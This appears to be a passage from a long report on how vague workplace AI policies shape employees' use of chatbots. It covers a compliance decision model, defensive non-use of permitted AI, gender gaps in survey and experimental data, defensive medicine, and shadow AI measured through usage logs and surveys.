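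Another experiment raises doubts about K, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss, and so treats a 20% chance of losing 200 points as equal to a 2% chance of losing 2,000. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), participants decided whether to take from another person, and a third party with imperfect evidence decided whether to punish them. The expected chance of punishment strongly influenced whether participants took, but the size of the punishment did not. If employees behave the same way, threatening dismissal will have less effect than the model predicts unless they also think someone is checking.

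### Dislike of risk and of unknown odds

Calfee and Craswell assumed that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff. But many employees would give up something to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. When the limit is between 3 and 7 hours, Sam's average payoff from 10 hours is 30 points. If the penalty for being caught is 200 points, that average combines a 90% chance of gaining 50 with a 10% chance of losing 150. Three hours would give him 25.5 points for certain. If he would give up 5 points to avoid the gamble, 3 hours is better for him than 10.

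Risk aversion therefore turns some bold people into cautious ones. It also leads more people to obey a clear limit. Someone with a K of 10 would gain 40 points on average by breaking the clear limit and a guaranteed 37.5 by obeying it, so even a mild dislike of risk would make them obey.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, even though they have no reason to think the unknown mix is worse. Employees rarely know the odds that a manager will object to something. One simple way to model an ambiguity-averse employee is to assume that she judges each option by the worst odds she thinks possible.

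If she is unsure only where the limit lies between 3 and 7 hours, ambiguity aversion changes very little. Ten hours is past the limit wherever it lies, so not knowing the odds doesn't make it look any worse. She now chooses 10 hours if her K is below 24.5 rather than below 24, and 3 hours otherwise. The main effect is that she no longer considers compromises such as 4 hours.

Not knowing the penalty matters much more than not knowing the limit. Suppose Sam believes his penalty, K, could be anything from 10 to 30. If he goes by the average of 20, he uses AI for 10 hours. If he goes by the worst case, 10 hours is worth only 20 points to him, so he drops to 3 hours. A clause such as "misuse may lead to disciplinary action" may therefore frighten ambiguity-averse employees more than a vague limit does, but not colleagues who are comfortable with unknown odds.

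In *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, Stevenson (2004) explained criminal law's power to deter people who hardly know its rules mainly by uncertainty aversion. When people are unsure of the rules, he argued, they "play it safe" and keep well away from anything that might be illegal. He also thought this caution would always outweigh the extra boldness that uncertainty allows. Hoeppner and Lyhs's results count against that stronger claim, since their participants became too bold once the standard varied enough.

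Stevenson was writing about crime, so he was not worried about too much caution. People lose little by avoiding most conduct that comes close to being a crime. But the workplace uses of AI that come closest to being prohibited, such as summarising a client contract, may be among the most valuable.

### When uncertainty is harmless or useful

Uncertainty about rules doesn't always make people worse off. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov separated uncertainty about what a rule requires from uncertainty about the facts, the chance of detection and the size of the sanction. They asked how each kind affects the payoff of a risk-neutral person or firm, whether or not it changes compliance.

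They found that uncertainty about the rule does harm people when enforcers target the worst violations first, or when sanctions rise with the size of the violation. More uncertainty makes a firm more likely both to comply by a wide margin and to commit a serious breach. The serious breach increases what the firm can expect to pay, and complying by a wide margin saves it nothing compared with just complying.

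Companies seem to find legal uncertainty burdensome. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the paper, Baker and Raskolnikov cite an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. They might not accept higher taxes in practice, but their answers fit the theory.

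In their model, uncertainty about detection or the size of the penalty does no harm if it is unrelated to how hard the person tried to comply. Joel would not care whether his chance of being caught was exactly 7.5% or equally likely to be 5% or 10%, because the average is the same. This assumes he is risk-neutral and indifferent to unknown odds. But for the ambiguity-averse version of Sam, uncertainty about the penalty was the most harmful kind.

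Uncertainty can even help someone who must get approval first. Suppose Nadia has to ask before using AI for 5 hours, and the chance that her manager approves is 20% for each hour by which the limit exceeds her request. If the limit is exactly 5 hours, the manager always refuses. If the manager is equally likely to set it anywhere from 3 to 7 hours, the limit will be above 5 half the time, by an average of one hour in those cases, so Nadia gets approval one time in ten. A limit below 5 doesn't hurt her, because the manager would also have refused at exactly 5.

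Some workplaces approve AI use case by case, as the communications agency GingerMay did. In such a workplace, Nadia would not have to cut back out of fear. But this benefit exists only because the manager is so cautious. A manager who approved every request within a clear 5-hour limit would have let her go ahead every time.

#### One limit for different people

Some economists argue that vague standards can suit a varied population better than a single clear rule. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, describe two ways this can happen, one of which they call the smoothing channel. Under a clear standard, people with very different needs all choose the same level, just enough to avoid liability. Uncertainty removes the sudden jump in the penalty, so people can settle at different levels.

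Suppose AI is more useful to some employees than others, and their gain from x hours of use is ax − x²/2, with a equal to 8, 10 or 12. If each hour creates 5 points of risk for the firm, their ideal hours are 3, 5 and 7. A clear limit of 5 hours, with a 50-point penalty for exceeding it, makes all three choose 5. If the limit is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 hours, each hour of use raises the chance of exceeding it by ten percentage points and so adds 5 points of expected penalty. This matches the risk to the firm, so the three employees choose their ideal hours of 3, 5 and 7.

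This depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If K is 20, the same three people choose 6, 8 and 12 hours, which is too many for each of them. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci found that uncertainty improves incentives for people at the extremes but worsens them for people in the middle, so the overall effect depends on the mix of people.

The 2024 version of *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* describes a projection channel, which works through what people believe the rule requires. A person who doesn't know what counts as reasonable care will sensibly guess it partly from her own situation. The easier people find it to be careful, the more care they will assume the law expects. At work, a payroll clerk who handles salaries might take "responsible use" to mean very little AI, while a copywriter working on public adverts might take it to mean a lot, and both would be roughly right about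 their own jobs.

However, people's circumstances are not always a good guide to the risk. A new employee who can't yet do the work unaided may find AI especially useful and assume that a reasonable employer would let him use it a lot. He is also the least likely to notice its mistakes. A firm may be able to easily give payroll and advertising staff separate rules instead of relying on their guesses.

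*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) makes a different case for uncertainty. When an authority decides whether firms may take a certain action, uncertainty about its judgment can improve the selection of firms that go ahead. With AI use, employees who know their use is safe would go ahead, and those who suspect it isn't would hold back. Nadia and Joel do not sort themselves this way, because they differ only in their chance of being caught.

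Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also cite research on bonus schemes that are harder to game because people don't know exactly how each measure counts. A precise AI rule can invite similar gaming. If a firm banned pasting more than 100 words of AI text into a report, someone could paste 99 words at a time.

In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) nevertheless concluded that reducing legal uncertainty tends to increase both compliance and the gains of people subject to the law. This fits Joel, who returns to 5 hours and is better off when the rule is clear. Nadia also gains from clarity, but she was already complying, and she responds by using more AI.

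### How workplaces differ from the model

AI use varies in kind as well as amount. An employee may use it for 20 hours on public documents without any problem but break the rules in ten seconds by uploading one contract. The model still works if x is the riskiness of what she does, but riskiness is harder to measure than hours, and she and her manager may disagree about it. She may also use this wiggle room to persuade herself that whatever she wants to do is safe, as a later section discusses.

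Workplace penalties usually combine the types in the tables. Employers often start with a warning or some training and keep dismissal for serious cases, which resembles a penalty that grows from almost nothing and should encourage small breaches. But for some people, even a first warning is a large jump. An employee on probation or waiting for a promotion may have far more to lose from it than a colleague with a secure job. That difference could make the two respond differently to the same rule, just as the difference in being watched did for Nadia and Joel.

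The people who impose penalties may also hesitate when the rule is unclear. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) argues that in law, when it is uncertain whether someone broke the rules, larger fines may weaken deterrence by making others less willing to punish. If Nadia's manager were half as likely to discipline her under a vague policy, her K would fall from 40 to 20. Once she realised this, she would go from 3 hours to 10.

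Heavy use may also be easier to notice than light use, which would restrain Joel. Suppose his expected penalty stays at 15 points up to 7 hours and then rises by 5 points for each additional hour. He would choose 6.25 hours instead of 10. That is still over the average limit, but much closer to it.

Employees don't usually keep the whole benefit of their AI use, either. If AI saves Sam two hours and his manager fills them with other work, most of the gain goes to the firm, while any penalty still falls on him. If he keeps half the gain, his K of 20 affects his choices as a K of 40 would if he kept all of it, so under the 3-to-7 limit he drops from 10 hours to 3. The doctoral thesis *Defensive behavior in principal-agent relationships* reports experiments on this kind of caution, in which people deciding for someone else choose worse options for that person to be surer of meeting a vague standard.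 The behaviour was very sensitive to how vague the standard was, but reducing the uncertainty or the decision-maker's financial liability did not always eliminate it.

People also follow rules for reasons other than the penalty. In a field study with Marco Fabbri, Hoeppner watched cyclists at a red light they could safely run. About 60% ran it, and adults standing nearby made little difference, but only about 10% ran it when children were watching. The legal penalty was the same each time, and in a follow-up survey most people said they wanted to set a good example. A senior employee with trainees may similarly use less AI than her K would suggest, or at least use less of it in front of them.

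Finally, nobody in the model can find out where the limit is before choosing, but at work a short message to a manager may settle it. If Nadia could learn the exact limit in advance, her average payoff would rise from 25.5 points to about 36.8. Joel's would rise only from 35 to about 38.6, because he already does fairly well by ignoring the limit and would keep ignoring it if it turned out to be below about 4.5 hours. If the embarrassment or unwanted attention of asking takes 5 points off each of their payoffs, Nadia will ask and Joel won't, so their manager will hear questions mostly from people who were already being careful.

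## Defensive non-use of permitted AI

An employee who decides that asking her manager for permission to use AI isn't worth the trouble may do the job without it. If the manager would have said yes, this is defensive non-use. It leaves almost no trace because the work still gets done, no file goes where it shouldn't, and no client complains.

### From doubt to abstention

The consultant with the forty-page client contract might doubt that "use AI responsibly" allows her to use AI on a document full of a client's prices. Her firm hasn't named a penalty for misuse, so she imagines losing the client and her job, though a first mistake might bring only a reminder. Asking her manager could settle the matter, as it could for Nadia in the decision model, but it would put her plan on record, and a manager who is also unsure may find it safest to say no. So she reads the contract herself, and nobody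 notices that she avoided using AI.

The consultant's manager is unlikely to notice that she is avoiding AI she is allowed to use, because reading contracts is part of her job. He hears about AI when someone misuses it, which gives him a reason to tighten the rules but not to clarify them. A colleague who goes too far may get a warning and learn where the limit is, but nobody corrects the consultant for using AI less than the rules allow, so her caution can last a long time even though a one-line email could end it.

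This chain of steps is a hypothesis. Surveys can show who uses AI and what reasons non-users give, but a worker's stated reason doesn't show whether she understood the rules correctly.

### Telling fear apart from good reasons

Many people avoid AI for reasons unrelated to unclear rules. The consultant may expect the chatbot to miss an important clause, or think that checking the summary would take as long as reading the contract. She may object to how AI companies gathered their training data. A clearer policy would not, and should not, change her mind on these points.

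Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* describes a survey in which economists asked 18,000 Danish workers about ChatGPT between November 2023 and January 2024. About 40% said they needed more training, 35% said their employer restricted use, and 10% cited fear of being replaced. Either of the two larger groups could include defensive non-users. Some of the 35% worked under real bans, but others may have only assumed there was one. Those who said they needed training may have been unsure what was allowed or how to write a prompt.

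The survey weakens the rival explanation that people abstain because they don't know how useful the tool is. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, 50–60% still didn't intend to use it. The economists told some workers how much time experts thought it could save them. Those workers came to expect bigger savings, but a follow-up survey found that they were no more likely to use it.

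Each reason for abstaining should respond to a different remedy, and a study could use this to separate them.

| Reason for not using AI | What should change it |
|---|---|
| Fear of breaking an unclear rule | Written permission for that task |
| Not knowing how | Training |
| Distrust of the output | Evidence of accuracy, or a quick way to check |
| Poor fit with the task | A better tool |
| Ethical objection | Usually nothing an employer can put in a policy |

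Researchers would first ask managers to decide privately which AI uses they allow for a list of ordinary tasks. Workers would then mark each use as allowed, banned or unclear, and say whether AI would help. That would already show how often workers avoid a helpful use that their manager accepts.

Next, the researchers would randomly give some non-users written permission for named tasks, show others how accurate the tool is on those tasks, do both for a third group, and leave the rest alone. If 15 in 100 start using AI after getting only permission, compared with 5 in 100 of those left alone, then fear of the rule was enough on its own to stop about 10 in 100. The third group is needed because people who both fear the rule and distrust the tool would need both remedies.

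Telling workers that AI is permitted might lead them to admit to use they had been hiding, which could be mistaken for new use. The researchers would therefore need usage logs as well as workers' answers. The message must also say only that AI is permitted, because a boss who sounds keen on AI affects more than workers' understanding of the rules.

### Worry and ChatGPT use in the Regensburg survey

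*Chat First, Worry Later*, a University of Regensburg study, measured how far personal worries limit AI use when an employer sets no rules. It surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. A third worked in IT and technology, and more than three quarters were under 35. Of the 224, 121 said their employer placed no limits on ChatGPT, and 103 reported at least one, such as having to anonymise data first.

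Everyone also answered six questions about privacy in general, for example whether it bothered them when companies sold their personal information. The researchers compared these answers with how often people used ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 4, and how many kinds of work they used it for.

| | No restrictions (121 people) | Some restrictions (103 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of privacy concern with frequency of use | −0.23 | −0.01 |
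| Correlation of privacy concern with kinds of use | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Average frequency of use | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| Average number of kinds of use | 2.66 | 3.31 |

People who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer things where there were no restrictions, but worry made no significant difference where there were some. People with restrictions also used ChatGPT for more kinds of work, though no more often. The researchers concluded that employees without guidance fall back on their own judgement. This fits another finding, that people without restrictions used ChatGPT more often if they knew more about how it handles data, while this knowledge made no difference among people with restrictions.

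The effects are small. Someone without restrictions whose privacy concern was one standard deviation above average reported about 0.3 fewer kinds of use. The contrast between the two groups is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers modelled the groups separately and did not test the difference. Fisher's z-test, which compares two correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for frequency and 0.20 for kinds of use, so neither difference is statistically significant.

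The survey also measured something slightly different from defensive non-use. People who worry about companies collecting their personal data may well also worry about breaking an employer's rule, but the two worries are different. And "No restrictions" could describe a firm that had said nothing or one that had clearly told staff to use ChatGPT as they liked.

The data date from about early 2024, when OpenAI's business plans for ChatGPT were new and few workplaces had them. Those plans keep customers' data out of model training by default, which may have eased some of the worry since. Everyone in the sample was already using ChatGPT at work, so the sample excludes anyone whose worries had stopped them completely, the group most relevant to defensive non-use.

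### Danish workplaces with and without encouragement

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did include people who had never used AI. The two economists, who also ran the earlier Danish survey, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They covered the same 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

Where employers did not encourage AI use, provide a chatbot or offer training, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. These figures were 76% and 18% where employers only encouraged AI use, and 93% and 28% where they did all three. The estimates compare workers in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience.

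The 41% comes from a mixed group, so the jump from 41% to 76% doesn't show how many people unclear rules had been holding back. Among all workers, 42% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them without encouragement, 6% said it banned them, 13% said it had no policy and 18% didn't know. Just over half of the workers without encouragement therefore had no policy or didn't know of one, and the rest had a clear answer. The questionnaire separates workers who didn't know from those who knew they were allowed to use chatbots, so the two groups could be compared to measure the effect of doubt.

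Encouragement also seems to do more than remove fear. In Humlum and Vestergaard's model of chatbot adoption, anything that only makes starting easier brings in people who gain less from the tool, which lowers the average benefit among users. Yet users whose employers encouraged them were more likely to report saving time and doing better work, perhaps because managers helped them find good uses. The model assumes, though, that the people with the most to gain start first. If careful people also have a lot to gain, removing their fear could raise the average benefit by itself.

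#### Gaps between groups of workers

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that without encouragement, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used a chatbot for work. The gap was 5 points with encouragement and 3.6 points with employer training. The gap between younger and older workers was about 40% smaller with encouragement. However, encouragement alone may have widened the gender gap in frequent use, while training narrowed it at every level of use.

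The gender gap in chatbot use was 12 points without encouragement and 5 points with it, as one would expect if unclear rules held women back more than men, but there are other explanations. In the first Danish survey, women who faced a barrier most often cited a lack of training, while men were more likely to cite employer restrictions or confidentiality. Percentage-point gaps also shrink when nearly everyone uses a tool, and overall use was 47% without encouragement and 83% with it. If the workforce were half women, men's odds of having used a chatbot would be about 1.6 times women's without encouragement and 1.4 times with it, a much smaller change than the percentage-point gap suggests.

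*The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of working Danes by the polling company Ipsos and the network Connected Women in AI, found that a gender gap remained in June 2026.

### Who stops when a teacher bans AI

Where Danish employers banned chatbots, use fell to about a third of its usual level, but roughly 80% of the gender gap in use remained. Because the gap shrank much less than use did, a larger proportion of women than men must have given up chatbots.

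Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) tested this with an experiment in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* Between November 2023 and April 2024, they surveyed 595 students at NHH, a leading Norwegian business school. Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy. The professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT for a randomly chosen half of the students and explicitly forbade it for the rest. The students then rated how likely they were to use it during the course.

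| Likely or very likely to use ChatGPT | Allowed | Forbidden | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 |

The gap between men and women was small and not statistically significant when the professor allowed ChatGPT, but the ban produced a large gap. Women with the highest admission grades reacted most to the ban, while men's reactions hardly varied with their grades. The finding about grades is weaker because only 328 students reported a grade and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The students were also predicting their behaviour in a hypothetical course.

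A ban is a clear rule. The women who said they would stop were choosing to obey it, and the two thirds of men who said they would carry on knew they would be breaking it. The experiment therefore shows who says they would obey a ban, but it can't show what an ambiguous policy does, because no student read one. Two more versions would have been useful, one in which the professor said nothing and one in which the professor asked students to "use ChatGPT responsibly". Detecting a difference between, say, 75% and 85% of students would take about 250 people per version, or about 1,000 across all four.

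The results suggest how silence might affect men and women differently. Suppose students think a silent professor is equally likely to allow or forbid ChatGPT, and their intentions fall halfway between their answers for those two cases. Then 77% of men and 64% of women would use it. This 13-point gap would arise even though both groups interpret the silence the same way, because women respond more strongly to the chance of a ban.

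In the survey, 75.7% of the men and 60.7% of the women said they used AI tools occasionally or all the time. These numbers are close to the halfway estimates, but the match may be a coincidence. They describe general use, not plans for one course, and some students answered after December 2023, when the school published clear guidelines on AI. Carvajal and her co-authors suggest that, before then, some students may have taken the absence of a rule to mean that AI was not allowed.

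The gender gap in using AI "all the time" appeared among students surveyed in 2023 but not among those surveyed in 2024, which would be expected if the guidelines reassured women. But the 2024 group was small and took different courses, and men in it were still more likely to pay for a subscription.

Some women may also have had ethical reasons for not using ChatGPT. Asked whether using it to help solve assignments was the same as cheating, 64% of men disagreed, compared with 50% of women. Students who think AI help is cheating have a reason to avoid it even when no rule forbids it.

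### Defensive medicine

Over-caution under a vague standard has been better measured among doctors. Malpractice law in the United States requires doctors to take reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether they did. Ordering tests or avoiding patients mainly to protect oneself from lawsuits is called defensive medicine.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, who had serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared states that changed their malpractice laws with states that did not. Where reforms directly reduced liability pressure, for example by capping damages, spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9%. Deaths and complications did not rise substantially, which suggests that much of the spending that was cut had probably protected doctors while doing little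 for patients.

Ordering extra tests and avoiding permitted AI are both choices that are easier to defend afterwards. A doctor may have to explain to a court why she skipped a scan, just as a consultant may have to explain to a manager why she used a chatbot. Doctors also avoid risky work. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by dropping procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

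The parallel is limited because the reforms made lawsuits less costly but left "reasonable care" as vague as before. The spending study therefore measures how doctors respond to a smaller penalty, not how much less cautious a clearer standard would have made them. It does suggest that an employer who can't yet write a precise AI rule could reduce over-caution by promising not to discipline employees for honest mistakes.

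### Who pays for the caution

Much of the immediate loss from defensive non-use falls on the employer. Danish chatbot users estimated that the tools saved them about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Of those who saved any time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took more breaks or leisure. A firm therefore loses work when its careful staff avoid AI. Workers may overestimate their savings, but chatbots have improved a great deal since late 2024, so firms may now lose more work when staff avoid them.

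Workers who did not use chatbots had not measurably lost pay by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the earnings of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers'. Chatbots may have helped them learn the new job, or people changing jobs may have had more use for a chatbot.

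Avoiding AI could hurt people later, in hiring and promotion. Carvajal and her colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to score imaginary graduates for an entry-level job. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI, but men got no such increase. Of the managers, 65% would promote an imaginary worker who had become more productive by using AI. The women most likely to obey a ban were therefore among those with the most to gain from learning to use AI.

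AI can still affect the work of people who avoid it. In the Danish survey, about 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots. Among teachers the share was 10%, and the extra work came mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' AI use.

A consultant who reads a contract herself helps her firm if a chatbot would have got the client's prices wrong. But when the rules are unclear, the people who stop using AI are often the ones who would have removed the client's name and checked every figure against the original. Colleagues who worry less about confidentiality and accuracy keep using it, and their unchecked summaries go to the same clients.

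## Shadow AI and how unclear rules get bent

One of the consultant's bolder colleagues pastes the same kind of contract into his personal chatbot account. Like Joel in the decision model, he may have worked out that he has little to lose. But he may also think of himself as someone who follows the rules, and have interpreted "use AI responsibly" in a way that allows what he wanted to do. Unclear rules leave people wiggle room, which is space to interpret the rules in their own favour, and people use it even when they face no penalty either way.

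### A traffic light that turns yellow

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) gave 1,620 Americans a short computer task. Participants moved a circle up to a red traffic light and then over a finish line. They each started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point for every second they took. The rule was to wait until the light turned green, but participants knew nobody would punish them for moving early.

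In one version, the light went from red to green after 12 seconds, and 58% of participants waited for green. In another, it turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12, and 39% waited for green. Each version had about 200 participants, so the true drop could be from about 9 to 29 percentage points.

More than half of the participants gave up about 50p to obey a clear rule, although Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that everyone will move at once when there is no penalty. The yellow light led some people like them to break the rule. The share who moved on red stayed the same, and all the extra rule-breaking happened during the three seconds of yellow. By then, these participants had already given up about 35p by obeying, and they used the yellow light as an excuse to keep the last 15p.

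The researchers then asked 1,606 other people to rate how socially appropriate it was to move after 9 seconds, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate). The average was 1.81 if the light was still red and 2.49, almost exactly the middle of the scale, if it was yellow. Raters could earn a bonus by matching another person's answer, so they had reason to report what they thought most people believed. They also expected fewer people to wait for green when the light turned yellow (48%) than when it stayed red (55%).

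The experiment can't show whether unclear rules make people bolder overall, because it leaves little room to observe caution. Nobody could get into trouble by misjudging the yellow light, and a participant who waited beyond green would only have lost money. The rule was also easier to interpret than most AI use policies, since anyone who wanted to obey could see that yellow is not green. The experiment therefore measures how people use an excuse, not how they handle honest doubt. The researchers suggest testing rules with ambiguous wording next.

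### Bad examples and self-interest

Some participants also watched a second circle replay an earlier participant's moves. When the light had no yellow phase, 64% waited if the earlier participant had waited, 47% if that person had jumped the red light at once, and 39% if that person had moved after 9 seconds. The rise from 58% without an example to 64% was not statistically significant, but the bad examples made participants much less likely to wait.

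Seeing both a yellow light and a person who moved on yellow reduced waiting no more than seeing either one alone. Molleman and colleagues suggest that some people look for any reason to bend a rule, and that one reason is enough. Others waited regardless. Even in the version with the least compliance, where participants saw both a yellow light and someone jumping the red, 31% waited for green.

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, compared legal rules with legal standards. When participants knew nothing about how other people behaved, the two had similar effects on compliance. The effects differed when participants learned about social norms, and a norm of disobeying had a much greater effect than a norm of obeying. A second study found a similar relationship between ambiguity and self-interest.

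This helps explain why the yellow light mattered even to people who did the task alone. Every participant earned more by hurrying, so they all had a reason to take advantage of the ambiguity. A vague AI policy might do little harm in a team where AI saves nobody any time and nobody sees a colleague ignore the policy, but few offices are like that now. In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 63% of employees who used AI had seen or heard of colleagues using it inappropriately.

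### Stress as an excuse

Tiresome rules can also give people an excuse to break them. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about what they call security-related stress, which comes from burdensome, complex or uncertain security requirements. They linked this stress to moral disengagement, in which people justify breaking a rule to themselves, for example by deciding that nobody will be harmed or that the security team brought it on itself. People who reasoned this way were more prone to break security policies deliberately.

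In their account, employees who can't make the rules simpler use the excuse to stop feeling guilty about ignoring them.

In *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 150 employees of a large Canadian academic institution and confirmed the result. The first sample came from an online panel covering many organisations, so the agreement is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one kind of respondent.

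Repeating a survey doesn't fix its design, though. People who have already decided to ignore a rule may call it burdensome to justify the decision, which would produce the same correlation in both samples. The replication also measured intentions to break the rules, which people may not act on, and the paper recommends more rigorous designs. The stress measure combines uncertainty with overload and complexity, so the link can't be attributed to ambiguity alone. An employer who replaced "use AI responsibly" with a 30-page manual might reduce uncertainty but add overload and complexity.

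### Workarounds by people who mean well

Many people who break security rules are also trying to protect the organisation. For *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse interviewed 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and UK. All of them knew the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 had found that security measures blocked their work, and 47 said following the official procedure slowed them down.

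Employees often compromised between following the rule and doing their job. One who had no encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care to protect the list. Thirteen described people using colleagues' logins, including a new team member who got his own access about four months later, when he was about to leave. The researchers call such home-made measures "shadow security" because security staff and senior managers usually can't see them.

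The employee with the memory stick already knew the rule and needed an encrypted stick rather than clearer wording. Other employees lacked clear guidance. Sixty-two said the company did not communicate adequately about security, and 57 learned what to do by talking to their manager or colleagues. The three managers in the study had received no security training. One employee described a personal routine as "not policy, my own best practice".

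Colleagues also taught each other ways around the rules. One employee said the first trick anyone taught them was to ask outside senders to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filters. A newcomer who learns this from a colleague may never find out that it breaks a rule.

The consultant's colleague might try to protect the client in a similar way, by deleting the client's name from the contract before pasting it into his own account. He would feel he had dealt with the risk, but the prices would still be in the text and his firm would have no control over where it went. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such measures create a false sense of security because employees understand only some of the risks.

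The counts show how many interviewees mentioned each problem, so they are not rates for the workforce. The employees volunteered after the head of information security encouraged them to in a company newsletter, which may have attracted those who cared most about security. The study also predates chatbots by several years. But it gives a reason not to assume that people who use unapproved AI tools are careless, and it shows how a company can remain unaware of problems with its rules. Eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the security problems they had reported. If employees stop reporting problems as a result, managers may conclude that the rules are working.

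### Personal accounts in usage logs

Security companies that monitor their customers' web traffic can see which accounts people use for AI, so their figures don't depend on self-reports. One of them, Netskope, found that 47% of AI users on its customers' networks used personal AI apps, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The data covered October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).

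The two latest shares add up to 109% because 9% of users switched between personal and company accounts, which leaves 38% who used only personal accounts. The share who switched had grown from 4%. These users already had an approved tool, and Netskope infers that the company versions lacked features or convenience. Some may also have preferred a conversation that their employer couldn't read.

In health care, 43% of workers still used a personal account, according to IT Brief New Zealand, which is 4 points below the 47% across all industries. Netskope (2026) reports a lower figure for health care, with personal use falling from 82% to 32% between December 2024 and December 2025 while managed use rose from 12% to 56%. But a further 10% switched between the two, and the three groups add up to 98%, so the 32% seems to leave out the people who switched. Comparing it with the 47% would make the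 difference 15 points instead of 4.

In Europe, personal use fell from 79% to 43% over a year and managed use rose from 28% to 72%, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. If both shares include people who switched between personal and managed use, as the all-industry figures do, about 15% of European users did so.

A second set of logs comes from LayerX, a security company that Akamai acquired. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations went through personal identities. This matches Netskope's 47% only by coincidence, because Netskope counted people rather than conversations. A few people account for much of the traffic. The average user had 36 conversations, and the busiest 5% had at least 144 each.

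Even under corporate identities, where people used a work email address, 14.4% of conversations ran on a personal subscription. Together with the conversations under personal identities, this means about 55% of all conversations ran outside company licences.

Logs record which account someone used, but not whether the employer allowed it. Walmart's 2024 policy, for example, let staff use outside chatbots if they left out private information, so using a personal account there would not always have been shadow AI. Logs also miss AI use on a personal phone that never connects to the company's network. The companies in the data pay for security monitoring, so they probably control AI more tightly than most employers do. Their figures may therefore overstate rule-breaking and understate the AI use that employers can't see.

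### What workers admit to

Surveys measure how often people do something less reliably than logs do, but researchers can use them to ask what people knew. The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global study that also provided the first section's figure on workplace policies. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), who led the research, report that it covered more than 32,000 workers.

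Of the employees who used AI, 44% said they had broken policies or guidelines with it at least once, so they knew of a rule at least by the time of the survey. More than half (56%) had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and some of them may have done nothing wrong.

About 27% of employees never used AI at work, so the 44% comes to roughly 32% of all employees and the 56% to roughly 41%. Of the employees who never used AI, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed, which is only about 4% of all employees. Using AI at least once while unsure whether it was allowed therefore seems much more common than avoiding it altogether because of the rules. However, the comparison understates defensive non-use, because an employee who uses AI for emails but avoids it for contracts counts as a user.

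#### Tools that workers believed their company had banned

The highest figure comes from PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). PagerDuty, which sells software that helps companies respond to IT failures, commissioned Wakefield Research to survey 1,250 office workers in April 2026. All worked outside IT and technology roles at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, with 500 from the US and 250 each from the UK, Japan and Australia. Among those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. At companies with at least 1,500 employees, the share was 72%.

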